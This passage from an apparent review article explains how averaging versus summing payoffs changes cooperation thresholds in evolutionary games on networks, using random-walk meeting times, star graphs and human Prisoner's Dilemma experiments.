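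The method traces strategies backwards in time. If payoffs have no effect, each player that updates copies a random neighbour, who had earlier copied one of its own neighbours. The history of a player's strategy therefore follows a random walk through the network. Allen and colleagues show that the expected time two players spend with different strategies equals the expected time until two random walkers starting from their positions meet. Weak selection barely changes these times, so the payoffs can be calculated from them.

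Let τᵢⱼ be the expected meeting time of walkers at i and j, and let pᵢₘ be the chance that a walker at i moves next to m, which is one divided by i's degree if they are neighbours. At each step a coin toss decides which walker moves. Then τᵢᵢ = 0, and for two different places

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ Σₘ (pᵢₘ τₘⱼ + pⱼₘ τᵢₘ).

This is a set of linear equations, one for each pair of players. For 1,000 players there are about half a million, which a computer can solve.

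Now let tₙ be the average meeting time for two walkers who start at the two ends of an n-step random walk, with the first end more likely to be a player with many links. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's rivals are two steps away. If T is the expected time until one strategy has taken over, the cooperator pays c for all of T, and its neighbours share its strategy for T − t₁. A player two steps away shares it for T − t₂, and that player's neighbours, three steps from the cooperator, for T − t₃. The cooperator earns more than its rival if

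−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

T cancels, and the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

provided that t₃ is greater than t₁. If t₃ is smaller, the ratio is negative. Selection then never favours cooperation, but it can favour paying a cost to harm others. A positive critical ratio is always above 1.

On a regular network, the meeting times are easy to work out. In the long run a walker is equally likely to be anywhere, so two walkers are in the same place 1/N of the time, and on average N steps pass between one meeting and the next. The first of those steps puts them one link apart, so t₁ = N − 1. The other times follow from

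tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + N·rₙ − 1,

where rₙ is the chance that an n-step walk ends where it began. One step never does, and two steps do with probability 1/k. So t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k, which gives

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For large N, the benefit-to-cost threshold for cooperation is k, as Ohtsuki and colleagues found. With k = 10, the threshold is 12.3 in a population of 100 and 10.4 in a population of 500, which is why their simulations fitted the simple rule better in larger populations. If everyone is linked to at least half the population, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

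Links can also have different strengths. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* covers networks where every player's links have the same total weight, and captures the network's effect in a single "effective degree", which replaces k.

### The star under death-birth updating

On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the leaves. A walk of one or three steps has one end on the hub and the other on a leaf, so t₃ = t₁. The denominator is therefore zero, and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation.

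This is because the hub is each leaf's only neighbour, so it fills any empty leaf position whatever its payoff. When the hub's position is empty, the leaves compete to fill it, and each of them has played only with the hub. Every leaf received b if the hub cooperated and nothing if it defected, so the leaves' payoffs differ only by the cost of cooperating. A cooperating leaf therefore has a payoff c lower than a defecting leaf.

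Summing payoffs instead of averaging them does not help on the star. A leaf has one link, so its total and its average are the same. Averaging changes only the hub's payoff, which has no effect on the process, so the two versions are identical at any strength of selection. Allen and colleagues' separate formula for accumulated payoffs also has a denominator of zero on the star. Under imitation, the hub's total does matter, because leaves compare their payoffs with it.

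McAvoy and colleagues found that repeating the game can make cooperation possible on the star. Their players can use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A tit-for-tat hub stops helping leaves that defect, so the leaves no longer all receive the same amount. If λ is the chance of another round, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection when b/c exceeds (2 − λ)/λ, which is 3 at λ = 0.5 and about 1.2 at λ = 0.9. The same condition holds in a large well-mixed population, so the star neither helps nor harms cooperation in this case.

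### Joining two stars

A single extra link can make cooperation possible. Allen and colleagues joined the hubs of two stars with n leaves each and found that, with averaged payoffs, the critical ratio is

(n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / (n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)).

This is 2.7 with ten leaves per star and 2.52 with 100, and it approaches 5/2 as the stars grow.

The limit can be checked with a second form of their result. Let πᵢ be player i's share of all link ends, and let τᵢ be the average time before two walkers who start together at i meet again. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random neighbour of i, picking one of its own neighbours at random, picks i. Then

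t₂ = Σ πᵢτᵢ − 2 and t₃ − t₁ = Σ πᵢτᵢpᵢ − 2.

On two large joined stars, half the link ends are at the hubs and half at the leaves. The walkers take 8 steps on average to meet again if they start on a hub and 6 if they start on a leaf, so t₂ = 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. A random step from a hub's neighbour almost always returns to the hub, but a random step from a leaf's neighbour almost never returns to the leaf, so t₃ − t₁ = 4 − 2 = 2. The ratio t₂/(t₃ − t₁) is therefore 5/2.

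With two hubs, the benefits no longer cancel. Suppose nearly everyone in one star cooperates and nearly everyone in the other defects. When the defecting hub's place is empty, its leaves, which earned 0, compete for it with the cooperating hub, which earned about b − c. When the cooperating hub's place is empty, its leaves, which earned about b − c, compete for it with the defecting hub, which earned 0. Both times, the cooperators earned more if b > c. The threshold for b/c is higher than 1 because defecting leaves still earn more than cooperating leaves of the same hub.

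Averaging does raise the threshold here. With accumulated payoffs, the same two stars have a critical ratio of 1.6 with ten leaves each and 1.07 with 100, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of leaves grows. Strategies cross between large stars so rarely that by the time one does, the leaves usually match their hub. A cooperating hub with n leaves has therefore earned about n(b − c) and a defecting one about 0, a difference that far outweighs any among the leaves. The table gives critical ratios for several large networks under death-birth updating. The accumulated-payoff figures for the last two come from applying Allen and colleagues' formula to those networks.

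| Large network | Averaged payoffs | Accumulated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, degree k | k | k |
| Star | none | none |
| Star whose leaves are linked in pairs | 8 | 4 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 5/2 | 1 |

So averaging may leave the threshold unchanged, double it or more than double it, but it does not rule out cooperation on any of these networks where summing would allow it. As on the star under imitation, the figures for accumulated payoffs hold only if δ is very small compared with 1/n.

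Joining the two stars through a leaf instead gives an averaged threshold close to 3. With m stars whose hubs are all linked to one another, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 2 for three stars and approaches 3/2 as m grows. The average degree k of these networks is about 2, so with many stars cooperation is easier than the rule b/c > k suggests.

### What a critical ratio leaves out

Allen and colleagues calculated the averaged-payoff ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, from ten models that included Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert networks. On 71% of them, selection favours cooperation if b/c is high enough, and the threshold was always above the average degree. Cooperation became harder and eventually impossible as the average degree rose. But two networks can have the same list of degrees and different thresholds, so no formula based on degrees alone can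 be exact. Their formula for the ratio matched simulations on networks of 100 players in which cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%.

*Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) explains that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare networks. Selection favours cooperation when b/c is above this ratio, but a network with a low critical ratio can have a weak effect above it. For two networks of the same size, the gain in a cooperator's chance of taking over is proportional to b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂. Two joined stars with 100 leaves each have 202 players and a critical ratio of 2.5, while a regular network of 202 players with four neighbours each has a critical ratio of 4.1. But when b/c is above about 4.2, the regular network helps cooperators more, and at b/c = 10 the gain is about 20 times as large.

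The method also works for other models. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses the meeting times of two and three walkers to find critical ratios under death-birth updating when the game changes over time.

### Birth-death updating

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a large regular network. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. But the defector also gets help from the cooperator beside it, so both receive the same amount of help, and only the cooperator bears the cost of helping.

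Allen and colleagues give an exact formula for averaged payoffs on networks with unequal degrees. It uses the meeting times of a different kind of walker, which moves more often to neighbours with few links because these players have few places to send their offspring, so each of their neighbours copies them often.

 On a star the resulting ratio is negative for any number of leaves, and no benefit is large enough.

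Summing payoffs does not make cooperation succeed on a large star under this rule either. The individual that reproduces is almost always a leaf, so the hub keeps taking the strategy of a random leaf, while each leaf rarely changes strategy. Unlike under imitation, a cooperating hub therefore has no more cooperating leaves than a defecting hub. It receives the same benefits and bears nc more in costs.

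### Who pays and who receives

Averaging changes both a cooperator's costs and the benefits its neighbours receive. McAvoy and colleagues treated the two separately, letting each either grow with the number of neighbours or stay fixed. The table adds averaging for comparison, where kᵢ is the giver's degree and kⱼ is the receiver's.

| Model | Cooperator i pays | Neighbour j receives |
|---|---|---|
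| Accumulated payoffs | c·kᵢ | b |
| Averaged payoffs | c | b/kⱼ |
| Fixed cost, split benefit | c | b/kᵢ |
| Fixed cost, full benefit | c | b |

Donating a fixed amount of blood splits the benefit, because blood given to one patient can't go to another. Cleaning a park or publishing a discovery gives everyone the full benefit for a single cost. On a regular network, all four models are the same game with b and c rescaled.

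Averaging payoffs and splitting benefits give very different results on a star. If a hub and its 50 leaves all cooperate, averaging gives everyone b − c. With a fixed cost c per cooperator and a benefit b split equally among its neighbours, each leaf gives all of b to the hub and receives b/50 in return. The hub then gets 50b − c and each leaf gets b/50 − c, which is a loss if b < 50c.

McAvoy and colleagues prove that whether any ratio of b to c is high enough to support cooperation depends only on how the benefits are distributed. The costs affect how high that ratio must be. On a large star under imitation, accumulated payoffs support cooperation, so cooperation is also supported when each cooperator pays c once and gives the full b to each neighbour. Under averaging, each cooperator also pays c once, but no ratio supports cooperation on the large star. Averaging must therefore fail there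 because it divides the benefit by the receiver's degree.

Dividing the benefit by the giver's degree has the opposite effect. McAvoy and colleagues call a network a "rich club" if it has several hubs linked to one another and to every leaf. With six hubs and very many leaves, the critical ratio under imitation approaches 23 with accumulated payoffs, but zero with a fixed cost, whether the benefit is split or full. Under death-birth updating, only the split benefit has a positive critical ratio on a large rich club. Death-birth updating still does not favour cooperation on a single-hub star in any version, because the hub gives every leaf the same amount.

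A critical ratio below 1 means that cooperation can spread even when its cost exceeds the benefit it produces. McAvoy and colleagues show this on a star of 500 players with b = 0.1, c = 1 and a split benefit. Once more than about ten leaves cooperate, a cooperating hub earns more than anyone else, and the leaves copy it. When everyone cooperates, the hub earns almost 49 and each of the 499 leaves loses about 1. A leaf that starts to defect avoids that loss but soon copies the higher-earning hub again. At the most favourable strength of selection, everyone cooperated about 64% of the time.

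Less extreme networks have the same problem. McAvoy and colleagues studied a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, using a rule in which a player's own strategy competes with its neighbours' strategies. The critical b/c ratio was about 7.2 for accumulated payoffs, 2.6 for a split benefit and 0.85 for a full benefit. At the split-benefit threshold, 75 of the scientists were worse off than if nobody cooperated, and b/c had to reach 34 before everyone gained. With accumulated payoffs, cooperation that selection favours always leaves everyone better off.

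Redistribution can protect the poorest players, but it makes cooperation harder to establish. If cooperators put a fraction θ of the benefit into a pool for the whole population, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 players with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves lose by cooperating until θ reaches about one half, and at that value the critical ratio doubles. When McAvoy and colleagues made the hubs of a rich club give back to each neighbour as much as that neighbour contributed, selection opposed cooperation.

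### Splitting contributions in public goods games

Santos, Santos and Pacheco had already shown in 2008 that cooperation can benefit when players split their contributions among the public goods games they play. In a public goods game, members of a group can pay into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all members, including those who did not pay. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) reviews such games. Each player is the centre of a group that also contains its neighbours, so a player with k links takes part in k + 1 games and adds up its earnings from all of them.

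*Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) describes two ways to set a cooperator's contribution. A cooperator with k neighbours either contributes a fixed amount z to every game, for a total of (k + 1)z, or divides a total of z among its games. According to *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), scale-free networks increased cooperation strongly when players divided a fixed total, and less when they contributed a fixed amount per game.

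Splitting greatly reduces a hub's net cost of cooperating. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours with two links each, r = 2 and z = 1. If the hub contributes 1 to each of its 21 games, it gets back about 13.4, for a net cost of 7.6. If it spreads a total of 1 over the same games, its net cost is 0.36. In both cases it also receives a share of its neighbours' contributions to all 21 games. Averaging payoffs would reduce the cost too, but it would also divide these earnings.

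The advantage depends on the assumption that well-connected people belong to more and larger groups. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) separated group size from number of contacts. Unequal numbers of contacts then helped cooperation only in some versions of the game and under some copying rules.

### Choosing whom to help

In *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025) let cooperators choose which neighbours to help. Payoffs accumulate in their model, helping a neighbour lowers a cooperator's payoff by c, and players update by the death-birth rule. On Barabási-Albert networks of 20 players with an average degree of 6, the critical ratio tended to be lowest when each cooperator helped one random neighbour and highest when it helped all of them.

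A cooperator with a single recipient incurs the cost c only once, however many neighbours it has. McAvoy and colleagues had shown that, under weak selection, giving the whole benefit to one random neighbour is equivalent to splitting it among all of them. Much of the gain is therefore probably the same as with a fixed cost and a split benefit, although in Meng and colleagues' model each player keeps the same recipient throughout.

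They then searched for the best recipient for each player and found that players with few links should help their best-connected neighbour, while hubs should help their least-connected one. The dividing line is a degree of about N/(4ξ), where N is the population size and ξ is the average squared degree divided by the square of the average degree. In a population of 1,000 with ξ = 2.5, players with fewer than 100 links should give to their best-connected neighbour. If degrees are nearly equal, ξ is close to 1 and nobody reaches the dividing line.

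When hubs help players with few neighbours and those players help hubs, a cooperating hub keeps a high payoff because the neighbours that copy it also support it, while a defecting hub loses support as its neighbours start to defect. If everyone instead helps their best-connected neighbour, a cooperating hub draws in its small neighbours but also gives to a defecting hub, which it may then copy. If everyone helps their least-connected neighbour, defecting hubs gain little, but cooperating hubs earn too little for others to copy them.

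### Stronger ties between small players

With averaged payoffs, hubs usually hinder cooperation under death-birth updating. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, note that earlier work found higher critical ratios on networks with unequal degrees than on regular ones with the same average degree. Their model divides each player's payoff by the total strength of its links. They found that hubs can help cooperation if each link has a strength of 1/(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours of the players at its two ends. This makes links between players with few neighbours stronger than links between hubs.

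Allen and colleagues' formula suggests why this works. On large networks without dominant players, the averaged-payoff threshold is about 1/p̄, where p̄ is a weighted average of the chances pᵢ that a player's chosen neighbour chooses it back. Suppose a player has two links, one to a hub with 50 neighbours and one to another small player in the same position. If all links are equally strong, the player's pᵢ is 26%, because the hub almost never chooses it. With Wang and colleagues' link strengths, each small player chooses the other 96% of the time, and pᵢ rises to at least 92%.

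Wang and colleagues tested these strengths on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, including email, Facebook and collaboration networks, and found that the strengths lower the threshold in both pairwise and group games. Allen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by giving every player one partner with a much stronger link than the rest. As that link strengthens, the critical ratio falls towards 1, so selection favours almost any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost, even though payoffs are averaged.

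## 2012-2026: People and models that do not copy better-paid neighbours

The choice between sums and averages matters in the models described so far because a neighbour's earnings affect what a player does next. If people ignore those earnings, a hub's higher earnings do not help its strategy spread, whether payoffs are summed or averaged. Researchers in Zaragoza and Madrid tested this with more than a thousand people and found that a network with unequal degrees produced no more cooperation than a lattice.

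### Over a thousand students on two networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. They placed 625 on a square lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16. Their target distribution for that network gives an average of about 3.2 neighbours and only about 17 players with ten or more, so the hubs were few and small compared with those in the simulations.

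In each round a student picked one of two colours, which stood for cooperating and defecting, and played it against every neighbour. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. This is the weak prisoner's dilemma with b of about 1.43. Students exchanged their points for money at the end. They first played 51 rounds with the same neighbours, then 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed at random every round.

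With fixed neighbours, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40% and then slowly towards 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. The spread of individual behaviour, from students who almost never cooperated to a few who nearly always did, was also statistically indistinguishable between them. A later analysis of the same data, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), reports that cooperation settled at about 35% on both. In the second part, cooperation was low from the start, which may be partly because the same students had just played 51 rounds.

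Neither summing nor averaging payoffs predicts these levels of cooperation if people copy better-paid neighbours. In the 2005 simulations, cooperation at this temptation was high on scale-free networks with summed payoffs and close to zero with averaged ones.

### What the students saw

After each round, the students saw what each neighbour had played and an adjusted figure for what that neighbour had earned. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues divided the neighbour's total by the neighbour's number of links and multiplied it by the viewer's own number of links, so that nobody could guess how many links a neighbour had. In the tutorial's example, a neighbour called Ferdinand has two links and has won 10 points, so a viewer with five links sees 25 points next to Ferdinand's circle.

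Comparing this figure with one's own total gives the same ranking as comparing averages. Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, eight of whom cooperate. One of its defecting neighbours has two links, one to the hub and one to another defector.

| | Cooperating hub | Small defector |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in the round | 56 | 10 |
| Points per link | 3.5 | 5 |
| What the hub sees | 56 | 80 |
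| What the small defector sees | 7 | 10 |

The hub earned more than five times as much in total, but both players saw the defector ahead, so the experiment did not test whether people copy a hub with a large total. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues contrast their result with the predictions of Santos and Pacheco and others, but those predictions came from simulations with summed payoffs. Simulations with averaged payoffs had already found little or no advantage for unequal networks, so we can't conclude from the matching curves alone that people ignore earnings.

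Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the largest difference in earnings per link that a student saw nearby did not help predict whether the student cooperated next. This was also true on the lattice, where every student had four links and saw each neighbour's actual total. So people ignored totals when they saw them, at least when no total could be more than a few times the size of a typical one. Whether they would also ignore a neighbour earning ten times as much as everyone else is an open question.

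### Moody conditional cooperation

A student's own last move and the share of neighbours who had cooperated did help to predict the student's next choice. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to do so again if many neighbours cooperated too. Someone who has just defected is unlikely to cooperate next, and having more cooperating neighbours makes little difference or even lowers the chance.

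Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues fitted a straight line to each case. The column headings of their fits are muddled, so the chances of cooperating given below assume that the two columns are intercept and slope, as the text implies.

| Last move | Network | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | lattice | 46% | 58% |
| Cooperated | unequal degrees | 48% | 60% |
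| Defected | lattice | 35% | 20% |
| Defected | unequal degrees | 31% | 28% |

To check that the dependence on neighbours was real, they moved each student's whole series of choices to a random place in the network and repeated this a million times. The effect of the neighbours disappeared and the effect of the student's own last move remained, as expected if the dependence was real.

Automatic choices by the computer exaggerate the "mood". When a student did not choose within 20 seconds, the computer chose instead, and nine times out of ten it repeated the student's last move. This happened in about a tenth of all choices. If the fits include these automatic choices, and they were spread evenly, they account for about 8 of the roughly 21 percentage points between the cooperation rates of students who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The remaining gap is still large, and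 later experiments without automatic choices also found a large gap.

The choice between the two payoff schemes does not affect these lines, because they do not include earnings. They depend on the share of neighbours that cooperate, so they do not include the number of neighbours either. If neighbours cooperate as often as everyone else, cooperation stops changing at about 37% for the lattice lines and 39% for the others.

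A hub also cannot keep its strategy long enough to convert anyone. In the summed-payoff simulations, a successful cooperating hub hardly ever changes strategy. Here, an average player on the unequal network who has just cooperated does so again a little over half the time, so a run of cooperation lasts about two rounds, although a few people nearly always cooperate. A cooperating hub raises the chance that a neighbour with two links will keep cooperating by only about 6 percentage points, and it has no effect on a neighbour that has just defected. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no clear trend in cooperation with degree, though their figures for hubs are rough because there were so few.

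Four of the same researchers had predicted the outcome in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), using a model with a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators based on behaviour in earlier experiments. That evidence came from *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), which used similar payoffs on a smaller lattice. The model produced the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. It did not predict the slow decline in cooperation over the later rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors.

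### Experiments that changed what players could see

If people ignore their neighbours' earnings, hiding those earnings should not change how they play. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested this with 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice for 50 rounds. Five groups saw their neighbours' moves and total earnings from the last round, and the other four saw only the moves. They played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and everybody received one extra point per game.

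Cooperation started near 50% in both treatments and fell to around 30% after ten rounds, and Grujić and Lenaerts found no significant difference between the two distributions of cooperation. The moody pattern appeared in both. But players who saw earnings reacted to them. By their fitted model, a difference of ten points between a player and its neighbours raised the odds of switching moves by about 30% when earnings were hidden and by about 90% when they were visible. (Some link exists even when earnings are hidden, because the moves that a player does see largely determine them.)

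Grujić and Lenaerts take this as evidence that people imitate more successful neighbours, but concede that seeing someone earn more may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. They treat every decision as a separate data point, although each person made 50 of them, so the result is less certain than the very small p-values suggest. I don't think one experiment of this size settles the question, but it weakens the claim that people never look at earnings.

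Other experiments also leave the central question open. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), groups of 16 students on a lattice saw their neighbours' summed earnings from four games. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed a lattice experiment with 400 players, and Grujić and Lenaerts describe its evidence for imitation as borderline. Grujić and Lenaerts also recount a 2007 experiment in which Kirchkamp and Nagel showed some players each neighbour's payoff and others only the average payoffs of nearby cooperators and defectors. The two groups behaved alike.

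On a lattice, total and average earnings rank everyone the same way, so none of these lattice experiments could separate their effects. No published experiment on a network with hubs appears to have shown one group total earnings and another group earnings per link.

Hubs can still influence people without earning more. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The experimenters first identified the responders who cared most about fairness. When these people occupied the well-connected positions, the proposers around them made fairer offers. Influence similarly depended on who held the hubs in Szolnoki and colleagues' models with averaged payoffs.

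### Learning from one's own earnings

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) asked what kind of learning would produce moody conditional cooperation. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players its own probabilities of cooperating after each kind of move, which could change during play. They compared lattices, Barabási-Albert networks and random networks that they redrew every round.

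When players copied one another's chances of cooperating, the final level of cooperation usually depended on the network, and a different set of chances survived in each run. When players chose the best reply to their neighbours, everyone ended up defecting. Only reinforcement learning, in which a player compares its earnings per link with a target and becomes more likely to repeat a move that met it, matched the experiments. With a target halfway between P and R, about 30% of players cooperated on every network, and the players' chances of cooperating settled near those measured in people.

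Cooperation was about 50% when the target was between R and T. When the target was below P, players were content with mutual defection, and cooperation survived only on fixed networks. Cimini and Sánchez argue that modellers should stop using most copying rules for human behaviour. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they built the moody form into their players from the start. Their model explains the values people end up with better than it explains why people react to their own last move.

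Dividing payoffs by degree probably matters here too. In their game R = 1 and S = −0.5, so a cooperator with half its neighbours cooperating earns 0.25 per link, below a target of 0.5. With 20 links, its total payoff is 5, far above the target. If players compared total payoffs with one common target, hubs would be satisfied with almost any payoff and rarely change, while players with few links would keep switching.

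### When the target makes the choice of payoff irrelevant

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, proved that under weak selection this difference does not affect which strategy does better. In their model, a random player compares its payoff π with its own target α, called its aspiration, and switches strategy with a probability g(β(α − π)) that rises as the payoff falls short. Players may have different targets and different functions g. On any network, cooperators are more common than defectors on average if

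R + S > T + P.

The proof considers the case β = 0, where each player switches strategy at a fixed rate regardless of its neighbours, so every player cooperates half the time. On average, a cooperator then earns (R + S)/2 per game and a defector (T + P)/2, and the strategy that earns more satisfies its users more often. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them multiplies both amounts by the player's degree k, so the same strategy still earns more. Zhou and colleagues confirm that the condition is the same for averaged and accumulated payoffs, as long as a player's target does not depend on its strategy.

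With R = 1 and P = 0, this is the well-mixed condition T − S < 1. No prisoner's dilemma meets it, so cooperators are in the minority under both ways of counting. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks, and the condition held on all of them.

The size of the effect does depend on the way of counting. If g is the S-shaped curve of the Fermi rule, the proof implies that a player with k links who sums its payoffs cooperates more often than it defects by about

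βk(R + S − T − P)/8.

With summed payoffs in the weak prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.5, β = 0.01), a hub with 20 links cooperates about 49.4% of the time and a player with two links 49.9%. With averaged payoffs, both cooperate 49.97% of the time. Summing makes hubs slightly less cooperative than other players, whereas under imitation it makes them more cooperative.

Cooperation can win in the prisoner's dilemma if defectors have higher targets than cooperators. In the donation game with averaged payoffs, the gap between the two targets has to exceed c. By the same reasoning, if all players use the same g and sum their payoffs, the gap has to exceed c times the average degree, so here the threshold does depend on whether payoffs are averaged or summed.

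Zhou and colleagues also applied their method to players who copy one random neighbour, again with averaged payoffs. The critical ratio was negative on every network, so under weak selection, averaging rules out cooperation with this copying rule on all of them, not only on the star.

### Payoff memory

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014) responded to the 2012 experiment by looking for a copying rule that does not favour hubs. Their players add up their earnings over all neighbours and several rounds, without dividing by degree, and the totals reset to zero after a fixed number of rounds. Each player compares the average total of the cooperators in its neighbourhood, which includes itself, with that of the defectors, and adopts the strategy of the group with the higher average.

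The simulations used the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 1,024 players with an average degree of 6. At b = 1.9 and a memory of 30 rounds, cooperation was close to zero on scale-free (Barabási-Albert) and regular networks, but fairly high on random and small-world networks. Random and small-world networks supported more cooperation than scale-free ones for b between about 1.6 and 2. At b = 1.5, scale-free networks supported cooperation well. Cooperators were spread evenly over players of all degrees instead of gathering on the hubs.

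This is probably because a hub's total is only one of the payoffs in its group's average. Suppose again that a cooperating hub has 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate, and that each neighbour has one other link, to a defector. The hub earns 10, each cooperating neighbour earns 1 and each defecting neighbour earns b. The cooperators, including the hub, average 20/11, or about 1.8, so the hub keeps cooperating at b = 1.5 but defects at b = 1.9. Under proportional imitation with summed payoffs, it would never copy these defectors.

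The copying rule matters more than the memory. When Zhang and colleagues added the same memory to Santos and Pacheco's rule, scale-free networks remained the best for cooperation. They present their results as consistent with the 2012 experiment, but the two match only loosely. The students cooperated equally often on both networks, while cooperation in this model varies greatly between networks. The model's players also still base every decision on their neighbours' earnings.
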